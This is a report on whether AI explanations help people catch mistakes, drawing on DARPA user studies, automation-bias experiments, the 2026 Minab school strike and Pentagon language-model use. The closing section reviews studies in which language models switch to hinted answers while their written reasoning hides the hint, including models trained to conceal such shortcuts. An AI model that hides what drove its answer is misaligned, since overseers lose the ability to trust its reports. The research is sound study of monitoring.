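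Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested the procedure on 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a class in AI. They all watched the StarCraft AI lose a game and saw the same explanations of its search. They looked for faults in its reasoning at two points in the game, which together contained ten. The researchers had taken these faults from mistakes the AI actually made, exaggerating the ones that were too small to notice. In one, the AI predicted that a player would gain two units of a certain type in a single round, although the player's only building for producing them could make just one per round.

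A coin toss decided who used the review procedure.

| | With review (33 people) | Without review (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that were real faults | 18% | 12% |

The review clearly helped, and more people in the review group found each of the ten faults. The paper says they were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. On average, they found about three times as many faults as people without the review.

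It isn't clear which part of the procedure made the difference. Dodge and colleagues thought it was important to ask users for a prediction before showing them what the AI did, so that they would second-guess the AI instead of going along with it. But both groups in this experiment made predictions. Only the review group had to explain why the AI had acted as it did, suggest what it should change, and finish one part of the explanation before going on to the next. They could also label the problems they found. Much of the benefit may come from making people look at every part of the explanation.

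Even when they used the review, people who knew that the AI would lose and had between 10 and 40 minutes for each of the two decisions missed more than three-quarters of the faults. More than four-fifths of the problems they reported were not among the ten faults. A test team could tolerate these error rates, because several reviewers can pool their findings and engineers can check the false alarms. An operator who has to act on one decision has no other reviewers to consult and no engineers to check for false alarms.

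### An agent with no reasons to find

Charles River Analytics, which led another of DARPA's teams, ran into a more basic difficulty. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team trained an AI agent to play Amidar, an old Atari game in which the player tries to cover a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level. It would head towards an enemy and turn away at the last moment, which looked like skilful play.

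The team wanted to explain such moves with counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. A typical one is that the agent went west to avoid an enemy and would have carried straight on otherwise. But their software couldn't produce sensible counterfactuals, and after a lot of debugging they began to suspect that the problem was the agent. They removed some or all of the enemies, moved the player elsewhere on the board, and marked some areas as already covered. The agent's score fell sharply every time, even when the game had become no harder.

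The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met but had learned no general rule about enemies. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in a scene that isn't in the script. They conclude that its moves were "fundamentally unexplainable".

The explanation tool's failure was useful in this case because it led the researchers to a fault that the score did not reveal. A tool that always produced a plausible explanation would have been worse. Someone who sees the agent swerve away from an enemy will readily believe that it swerved to avoid the enemy, and a heat map with a bright spot on the enemy would strengthen that belief.

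For their main user study, the team moved to a small StarCraft II game in which the player defends a base with two groups of marines and can hand one group to an AI. The researchers designed the AI to fail in about a third of the rounds, under particular conditions, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of marines was odd. Players first did the task alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI after studying explanations of its actions.

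Players understood the AI better and scored higher once they had the explanations. They used it more in the rounds where it would do well and less in those where it would do badly. Some also lured enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the AI would not fail. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. The paper does not give the number of participants.

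The players' first ideas about the AI were often wrong and hard to change. Some saw a few failures, decided that it was terrible, and were reluctant to use it again. Others described it as if it were a person, "scared of the big enemies", when it was following a simple pattern such as attacking whatever was nearest. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail in that way. They had all played StarCraft for 50 to 100 hours, but this did not prevent these mistakes, because it had taught them what to expect from commercial game software, which is designed to behave predictably.

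To overcome this, an experimenter took the players through the display and had them read several explanations aloud and say what they meant. The fault was also easier to explain than it would be in most real systems. The researchers had planted it, as in the test on 27 students with the husky photographs, and this one could be described in a single sentence. Nobody can describe what a network has learned about radar clutter that briefly.

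### More agreement without better decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability justifies. A person may act on wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

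The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output despite good evidence that it is reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

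Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can make people accept the output more often without making their reliance more appropriate. In an invented example, a system labels 100 images "friendly" or "enemy" and gets 70 right, and an operator accepts or rejects each label. Because there are only two labels, rejecting a wrong one gives the right answer.

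| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 12 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Labels accepted in total | 68 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 56 + 18 = 74 | 63 + 11 = 74 |

With explanations, the operator agrees with the system 14 more times. Seven of those agreements prevent mistakes and seven cause new ones, so the number of correct decisions stays the same. The result could still be worse if, for example, the new mistakes all involve friendly aircraft that the system labelled "enemy".

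Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran experiments on three datasets using an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could in principle correct the other. People and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

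Bansal and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, explanations improved decisions only when the AI alone was more accurate than both the person alone and the person working with the AI. Suppose the system in the invented example is right 90 times out of 100, and the operator accepts right and wrong labels at the same rates as before. Correct decisions then rise from 78 without explanations to about 85 with them. A researcher could report that explanations had improved performance by seven points, although the operator had become worse at catching the system's mistakes and would have scored 90 by accepting every label.

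Researchers who test explanations therefore have to report separately how often people accepted wrong advice. If they report only overall accuracy or average trust, a tool that makes people more gullible can look like a success as long as the AI is accurate enough.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Some studies do report less over-reliance. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of research on people working with AI, cites *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and *To Trust or to Think*. The second attributes the reduction to "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an answer, such as committing to their own answer first.

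An explanation is most likely to expose a mistake when checking it takes less work than redoing the task. For example, the StarCraft players studied by Druce and colleagues learned when to leave the AI switched off. They had a strong reason to learn this, because their score depended on it, and they could check the conditions described in the explanations by looking at the bottom left quarter of the map and counting their marines.

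This also fits the newsgroup classifiers, whose faulty cue was a word that anyone could judge. An analyst cannot as easily judge whether a highlighted patch of grass in a radar image is a faulty cue.

Turek's finding that explanations help more when the AI is wrong seems to contradict Bansal and colleagues, whose participants accepted more of the AI's wrong answers when given explanations. Both findings may be right for their own tasks, because an explanation of a wrong answer helps if it makes the error visible but does harm if it only makes the answer look better supported. There is no general answer to whether explanations reduce over-reliance, so a navy that buys an explanation tool would have to test it with its own crews and images.

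### Identifying aircraft, in nine countries and at West Point

Two related experiments come closer to a military task, although they tested advice without explanations. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had to look at the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds per aircraft, with some of these features partly or completely hidden. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

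The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. The description of the adviser made much less difference. People switched less than two percentage points more often when the algorithm was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still in testing.

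People can change an answer without showing automation bias, since the advice might be right. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five aircraft right, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following any adviser, so the 23% probably reflects how hard people found the task as well as how they felt about AI.

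Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice | 14% | 23% |
| Score on AI knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.53 | 0.27 |

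Elsewhere the paper gives the share of changed answers as 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the public, but in both versions the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. The cadets also paid more attention to how the adviser was described. They switched 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate for both. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and more doubtful about its accuracy. Among the public, people who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans clearly outnumbered those who disagreed, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

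Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education and experience of AI explain this, though they accept that they can't prove it. At least part of the difference seems to have a simpler explanation. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, as their practice scores show, so they had better reason to stick to their answers. The two surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became widespread in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task had not changed.

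The cadets' response to the description is hard to interpret because the researchers had randomised the advice, so the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets believed what they were told, which was reasonable and would be right in service if the description were true. But a crew that relies on a description depends on whoever wrote it. The US Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program had presumably done well on some earlier test, so it could also have been described as well tested.

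### How rarely anybody checks

Most researchers who propose explanation methods seem not to test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) describes a database search that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test on people, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported such a test.

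That figure is almost certainly too low. A paper that tested its method on radiologists but didn't use one of the chosen phrases in its abstract would count as untested. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated their method with users. They argue that even if their own search missed nine out of ten papers with user tests, the share would be only 7%. The true figure depends heavily on which papers count as being about explanation, but in every estimate a large majority did not test their methods with users.

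The existing tests are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers don't state how many people took part, and many used college students to evaluate tools meant for doctors or pilots. Some only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. Such tests measure whether people like an explanation, which was the easiest of DARPA's measures to satisfy.

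### From volunteers to trained crews

It is unclear how well these results apply to a military crew. About 85% of the participants in DARPA's programme worked without supervision, and none of the experiments above gave explanations to serving personnel who had only seconds to decide.

Training should make some difference. A crew that can identify an aircraft unaided can compare its own answer with the system's, and the cadets' results suggest that such people defer to the system less often. But this advantage depends on the task. An operator who can't read a radar image, or who sees only a building's place on a target list, is in much the same position as the volunteers who were guessing.

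Real systems also make mistakes less often than the ones in these experiments. Researchers need plenty of errors to study how people respond to them, so Druce and colleagues made their AI fail a third of the time, and Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right. Participants soon had reason to be suspicious, whereas a ship's crew may see months of correct labels before the first dangerous mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy stayed very high than with aids whose accuracy varied. Laboratory experiments may therefore underestimate how readily a crew would accept a rare wrong answer.

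The largest gap is that neither set of experiments tested explanations under time pressure. The aircraft experiments set strict time limits but gave no explanations, and the StarCraft experiments gave people plenty of time to study the explanations. Turek warned about the effort of interpreting explanations, so there is little reason to expect a heat map to improve a decision that must be made in seven seconds. It could easily make the decision worse by drawing attention away from the image.

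People who studied a system's past decisions and looked for the conditions in which it failed got better results. Armed forces could do this during acceptance testing or training, and DARPA's plan for the autonomy problem had operators read explanations in a review after each mission. Operators may not have time for this during operations. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US commanders in the war against Iran used AI to receive targeting information within minutes, when it had previously taken hours or days.

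## The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US forces were planning strikes with an AI-supported program called the Maven Smart System, and many people suspected that AI had mistaken the school for a military target. Most of what officials have told reporters points to an older kind of error, in which a database still listed the school as part of a naval base. Even an accurate explanation of an AI model would probably not have exposed that error.

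### The Maven Smart System

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military intelligence. The project's main software platform is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. Analysts used to consult several disconnected systems and sometimes worked from printouts, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven puts drone video, satellite and radar images, intercepted communications and documents on one map. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

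At least two parts of Maven rely on trained networks. Computer-vision networks search satellite and drone footage for possible targets, which appear on the user's screen in yellow boxes. Large language models summarise documents, answer questions and suggest courses of action. At the time of the strike, the language model was Anthropic's Claude. Another component ranks the aircraft or weapons available for a strike by factors such as distance, fuel and time to the target. That ranking could come from a trained model or rules that an engineer wrote.

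Published accounts of Claude's role disagree. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, writes that it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. The Decoder may therefore have counted targets that Maven helped to strike as targets that Claude suggested.

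People make decisions at two points. Analysts review the vision networks' labels, and a user selects a target, chooses a weapon and orders the strike. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an early example from a 2020 exercise in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm the choice. Once they did, the system sent the order to a rocket launcher, which destroyed the tank.

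Officers can approve targets very quickly. One senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, quotes an officer who described quickly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An officer may well be able to check in 45 seconds whether a box on a photograph contains a tank, but finding out whether a building changed its use ten years ago takes longer.

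The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, states that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse in other surroundings. Livingstone adds that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

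These figures are more than two years old, and CSIS reports that the system's performance has improved dramatically since then. They also measure how well the software recognises objects in images, but the school could have become a target without any image recognition, because it was a fixed building on a site that US intelligence had known about for years.

### What is known about the strike

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been inside the naval compound, but a wall built between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the rest. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, lists other changes visible in satellite images, including three public entrances, a sports field and walls in blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer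 (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

There is strong evidence that the United States fired the missile. Munitions experts found fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but that the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged on 19 May that the Pentagon's inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Early accounts described three missiles hitting the school, but later investigations found two.

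Death counts range from 156 to about 180. Shalev reports the two lowest, 156 from Minab's prosecutor (including 120 schoolchildren) and 157 from a United Nations fact-finding mission (including 123 children). Michigan Public (2026), carrying a March report from the US broadcaster NPR, gave at least 165. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gave at least 168, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The UN mission's count is probably the most reliable, because its investigators had more than six months and worked for neither side. On any of these counts, the strike was the deadliest reported in the war up to July, when Frankel (2026) reviewed the case for the Associated Press in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

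Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that in September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The mission's findings also include crimes by the Iranian government. The mission found that the school was the intended point of impact, and that US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The United States had not replied to the mission's three letters, so the mission had to infer what US officers knew. The finding about the point of impact is consistent with an error in the target data, since an accurate missile with the wrong coordinates hits the wrong building.

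### What officials have told reporters

Nearly everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. A general from outside Central Command took over the inquiry. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In May, Cooper said the investigation was coming to an end. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) still described the inquiry as unpublished.

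The accounts agree most about the outdated database entry. According to Just Security's summary of press reports on the preliminary inquiry from March, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to US commands, still classed the building as part of the naval base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that classification to create coordinates for the strike without checking it against current images. Such mistakes predate military AI. Just Security gives the example of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which US forces bombed in 1999, reportedly after relying on an outdated map.

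The Decoder, crediting the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst recorded changes at the Minab site in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

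The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the images used for the strike were seven years old. Their age can't fully explain the mistake, because images from about 2019 should already have shown the separate entrances and the play area. Perhaps nobody compared the images with the database entry, or somebody did but didn't recognise a school.

CNN reported on 7 July that people who looked up the target in military intelligence systems saw warnings that its entry was out of date, and ignored them. This is compatible with the story of the analyst's note, because software can flag an entry as overdue for review from its date alone, without access to a note in another system. If CNN's sources are right, people at Central Command had a reason to check the building again before the strike.

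Officials disagree most about the role of AI. In March, some told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably human. A week later, Albergotti (2026) was more definite in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by Semafor. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, said the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which planners select in advance, and had probably come from a list that the US had built up over decades. Military lawyers examine that list, and reviewers would have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would normally have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new images, but it was unclear whether anybody did.

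Much of this describes what usually happens, so it is weaker evidence about this case. Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made the same error, since even an internet search could have found the school. That may be true of a system with internet access and instructions to look for schools, but it is little evidence about a system that receives a list of military sites and helps people strike them.

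On 18 September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. Officials told it that the unpublished review had found a "cascade of preventable failures", including gaps in the information about the site, cuts in civilian-protection staff and over-reliance on AI. They also said that Trump's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to compile targets. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The inquiry's conclusion on the role of AI remains unknown.

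Semafor's and Bloomberg's accounts could both be right. Maven could have recommended the site because it was already on the old list. In that case, people failed to correct the entry, and the software brought it to an officer faster and perhaps made it look better checked than it was. Just Security suggests that Maven may have "laundered" the old classification by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence". This is still only a hypothesis. The evidence for an outdated entry is fairly strong, but AI's contribution could be anything from negligible to substantial.

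### What an explanation would have shown the officer

The Pentagon has not published what the officer who approved the strike saw, or whether Maven displayed any explanation. The analysis below infers what different kinds of explanation would have shown if the database entry was wrong in the way officials describe. No inquiry has made these findings.

A heat map needs an image that a network has labelled, so if the school came from an existing list, there may have been nothing to map. But suppose a network had labelled the site "military compound" from a satellite image taken before the wall was built. A faithful heat map might have highlighted the watchtowers that then stood around the base. The towers were in the image and the network used them, so the map would have been correct, and it would probably have reassured the officer. On a current image, the officer might have spotted the sports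 field without a heat map, which could even have drawn attention elsewhere.

An officer can read a list of weighted factors without having to interpret an image. In an example with invented numbers, a very simple program adds up points for each site and recommends any site that scores above 5.

| Factor | Points | In the database | Contribution | In reality | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
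| Military facility | 5 | Yes | +5 | No | 0 |
| Part of a naval headquarters | 3 | Yes | +3 | No | 0 |
| Within range of available missiles | 1 | Yes | +1 | Yes | +1 |
| School, hospital or other protected site | −10 | No | 0 | Yes | −10 |
| **Total** | | | **9** | | **−9** |

The program recommends the school with a score of 9, and the officer sees the first column of contributions as the explanation. This explanation is completely faithful because the program adds these contributions to get the score. The impossibility theorem about feature attributions therefore poses no problem here. The program is also an interpretable model, and an officer could read its four rules and agree with them. With correct data, it would have scored the school at −9.

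The most misleading line is the zero beside "protected site". An officer would probably think somebody had looked for a school and found none, but the program would show the same zero if nobody had looked.

A written rationale from a language model would have had much the same weakness. Working from the database entry, the model might have written that the building belonged to a naval base, that the base supported Iran's military operations, and that the file listed no protected sites there. Each statement would have summarized the file accurately. Such a rationale may not reflect what the model computed, but solving that problem would not have corrected the file. The rationale might have been better if the model could search other sources. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. But the improvement would have come from the additional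 data, and the officer could have got the same benefit from the search result alone.

A provenance record, which shows where data came from, would have pointed to the actual fault. For the school, it could have shown that the classification dated from 2016 or earlier and the images from about 2019. If the systems had been connected, it could also have shown the analyst's note that the site had changed. An officer doesn't need to understand neural networks to see that a ten-year-old classification with an unresolved note should be checked again.

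Suppose a model *f* turns a record *x* into a recommendation *f(x)*. An explanation of the model describes how *f* got from *x* to *f(x)*. Provenance describes how *x* came to be in the database, which helps a person judge whether *x* still matches the world. The usual tests of heat maps compare the explanation only with *f*, so an explanation could pass all of them even if *x* no longer matches the world and the model recommends bombing a school. In the radar networks that used the ground around vehicles, by contrast, the images were accurate and the fault was in what the networks had learned from them.

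### Whether anyone would have acted on it

Provenance information would not necessarily have prevented the strike. If CNN's account is right, users received warnings about the age of the data and went ahead anyway. They may have been used to ignoring such warnings. Most naval bases are still naval bases ten years later, so an officer who dismisses every warning about an old entry will nearly always be right. This resembles the automation bias people show when an aid is highly reliable.

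Review dates can also mislead. According to The Decoder, people reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. A display that showed only a "last reviewed" date might have shown a recent one and made the officer more confident. To be useful, the record would have to show what the reviewer checked, such as whether they compared the classification with a new image.

Checking takes staff as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 targets carry a warning and each takes half an hour to investigate. Ten analysts could finish in ten hours, but one would need 100. Livingstone cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre by about 90% in February, and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the accuracy of the intelligence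 behind a target. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone used it before the strike.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using AI this way could work, even though officials blame the failure partly on over-reliance on AI. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and pass any conflict to a person. If the software flags that a public map shows a school at the target's coordinates, an officer can easily verify this by opening the map, even if nobody can explain how the software found the conflict.

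The lack of an alert is harder to interpret. It might mean that the site is still military, or that nobody has put the school on the public map. If officers come to treat the lack of an alert as clearance, they could check less than before. The software would also need sources independent of the target database, or it would just confirm the old entry.

There is little evidence yet on whether AI makes strikes safer for civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. The models used then were far weaker than today's, and Kraus notes that their detections were wrong more than half the time.

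Much will depend on how commanders use the time that AI saves. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that targeting may now move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that forces were using these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If that continues, automated checks will find more old entries, but the analysts who have to investigate them will also have more targets to review.

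## Language models in headquarters and the reasons they give

Armed forces have adopted language models quickly, partly because an officer can ask one why it recommends something. The reasons a model gives can leave out whatever changed its answer, so asking is not a reliable way around the opacity of trained networks.

### From reports to Congress to war plans

The US Department of Defense offers its staff language models through a website called GenAI.mil, which at first had only Google's Gemini. In late summer 2026 it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok and opened them to 3 million military and civilian workers, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The ChatGPT version went live on 31 August for work with "controlled unclassified information", which the government restricts although it is not secret, according to *The military's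 ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026).

Use has grown fast, from 1.5 million users in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*) to more than 2 million in a single week, a figure a senior official cited by late September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million are "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

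Much of this is probably office work. The officials in Hale's report described using the site to write reports to Congress. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that streamlines routine work for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. Other uses, such as Claude's role in Maven, are closer to combat. In 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit also announced Thunderforge, a project to help the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific use AI agents to draft and compare plans.

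Language models appeal to planners because, unlike heat maps, they let a staff officer type in any of the questions on DARPA's list, get a clear answer in seconds, and then argue with it.

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, writing that frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough" for them today. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened the company with two measures that Amodei called "inherently contradictory". TechRadar reports that one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. TechCentral.ie later reported that the government had penalized the company, which planned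 to challenge the penalties in court. Better explanations would do little to settle this dispute, because it is about how often the models are wrong, and nobody reads a model's reasons before a fully autonomous weapon fires.

### Where a written reason comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on the text so far. Suppose an officer asks which of two river crossings to use, gets the answer "the northern one", and asks why. The model then continues a conversation that already contains its recommendation. It was trained on vast numbers of explanations written by people, so it can produce good reasons for a northern crossing whether or not those reasons played any part in the choice.

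When a language model explains an earlier answer, it still has access to some of the internal values it computed for that answer, so an accurate explanation is possible. But initial training rewards only predicting text, and later training rewards answers that people or other software rate highly. Neither checks whether an explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

A chain of thought, the text a model writes as its reasoning before it answers, is more plausibly the cause of the answer. The text goes back into the network as input, so it can affect the answer much as figures on paper help a person finish a long sum. But it can be incomplete. Something in the question may influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning, or the answer may be largely fixed before the reasoning begins.

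### Planted hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by a few worked examples, and reordered the options in those examples so that the right answer was always (A). In other tests, they added a remark suggesting a particular answer. The models switched to the answer that the bias favoured and gave plausible reasoning for it, and their accuracy across 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 points. The researchers read 426 of these explanations and found only one that mentioned the bias.

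Developers have since trained models specifically to write long chains of thought, and this seems to have helped. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to questions. When the cue changed the answer, a Gemini model trained this way mentioned the cue 54% of the time, compared with 14% for an ordinary Gemini model.

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one of the options. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggested answer, an answer in the file's metadata, and a message stating that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Among the cases where the model switched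 to the hinted option, the researchers counted how often its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the hint, all six kinds | 25% | 39% |
| Mentioned the hint, only the kinds that raise a safety concern | 20% | 29% |

*Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary of the study, concludes that a chain of thought often doesn't explain how the model arrived at its output. Longer chains of thought weren't more reliable, since Claude's averaged about 2,060 tokens when they left the hint out and 1,440 when they mentioned it.

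In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model in six artificial settings that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them on more than 99% of questions. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

A staff officer who includes the commander's preferred option in a question gives the model a hint about the answer. If the commander prefers one of two crossings and the model recommends it with a page on bridges and weather, the model might have argued for the other crossing had the commander preferred that one. The officer can't tell whether it would have by reading the page more carefully. Chen and colleagues could tell that a hint mattered only because they had also asked the question without it.

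*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for the same fault without planting anything. It asked models whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers "yes" to both, with sensible-looking reasons each time, must be fitting its reasons to the answer in at least one case. The rate of this rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote out its reasoning first.

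That last model left out three-quarters of the hints in Anthropic's test. It did almost perfectly on one measure of faithfulness and badly on another, so a supplier's claim that a model's reasoning is "faithful" means little unless the supplier names the test.

There is a reasonable case for trusting chains of thought on hard problems. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning about the hint. Emmons and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, made some hints so difficult that using them took several steps of calculation, and their Gemini models then worked through those hints openly in the chain of thought. If this holds generally, written reasoning is more trustworthy on problems the model can't solve without it, which would include a complicated plan, than on simple ones where it can follow a hint directly. But the argument depends on how much a model can do without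 writing anything down, and that has changed a great deal since that study.

### A training run that hid the shortcuts

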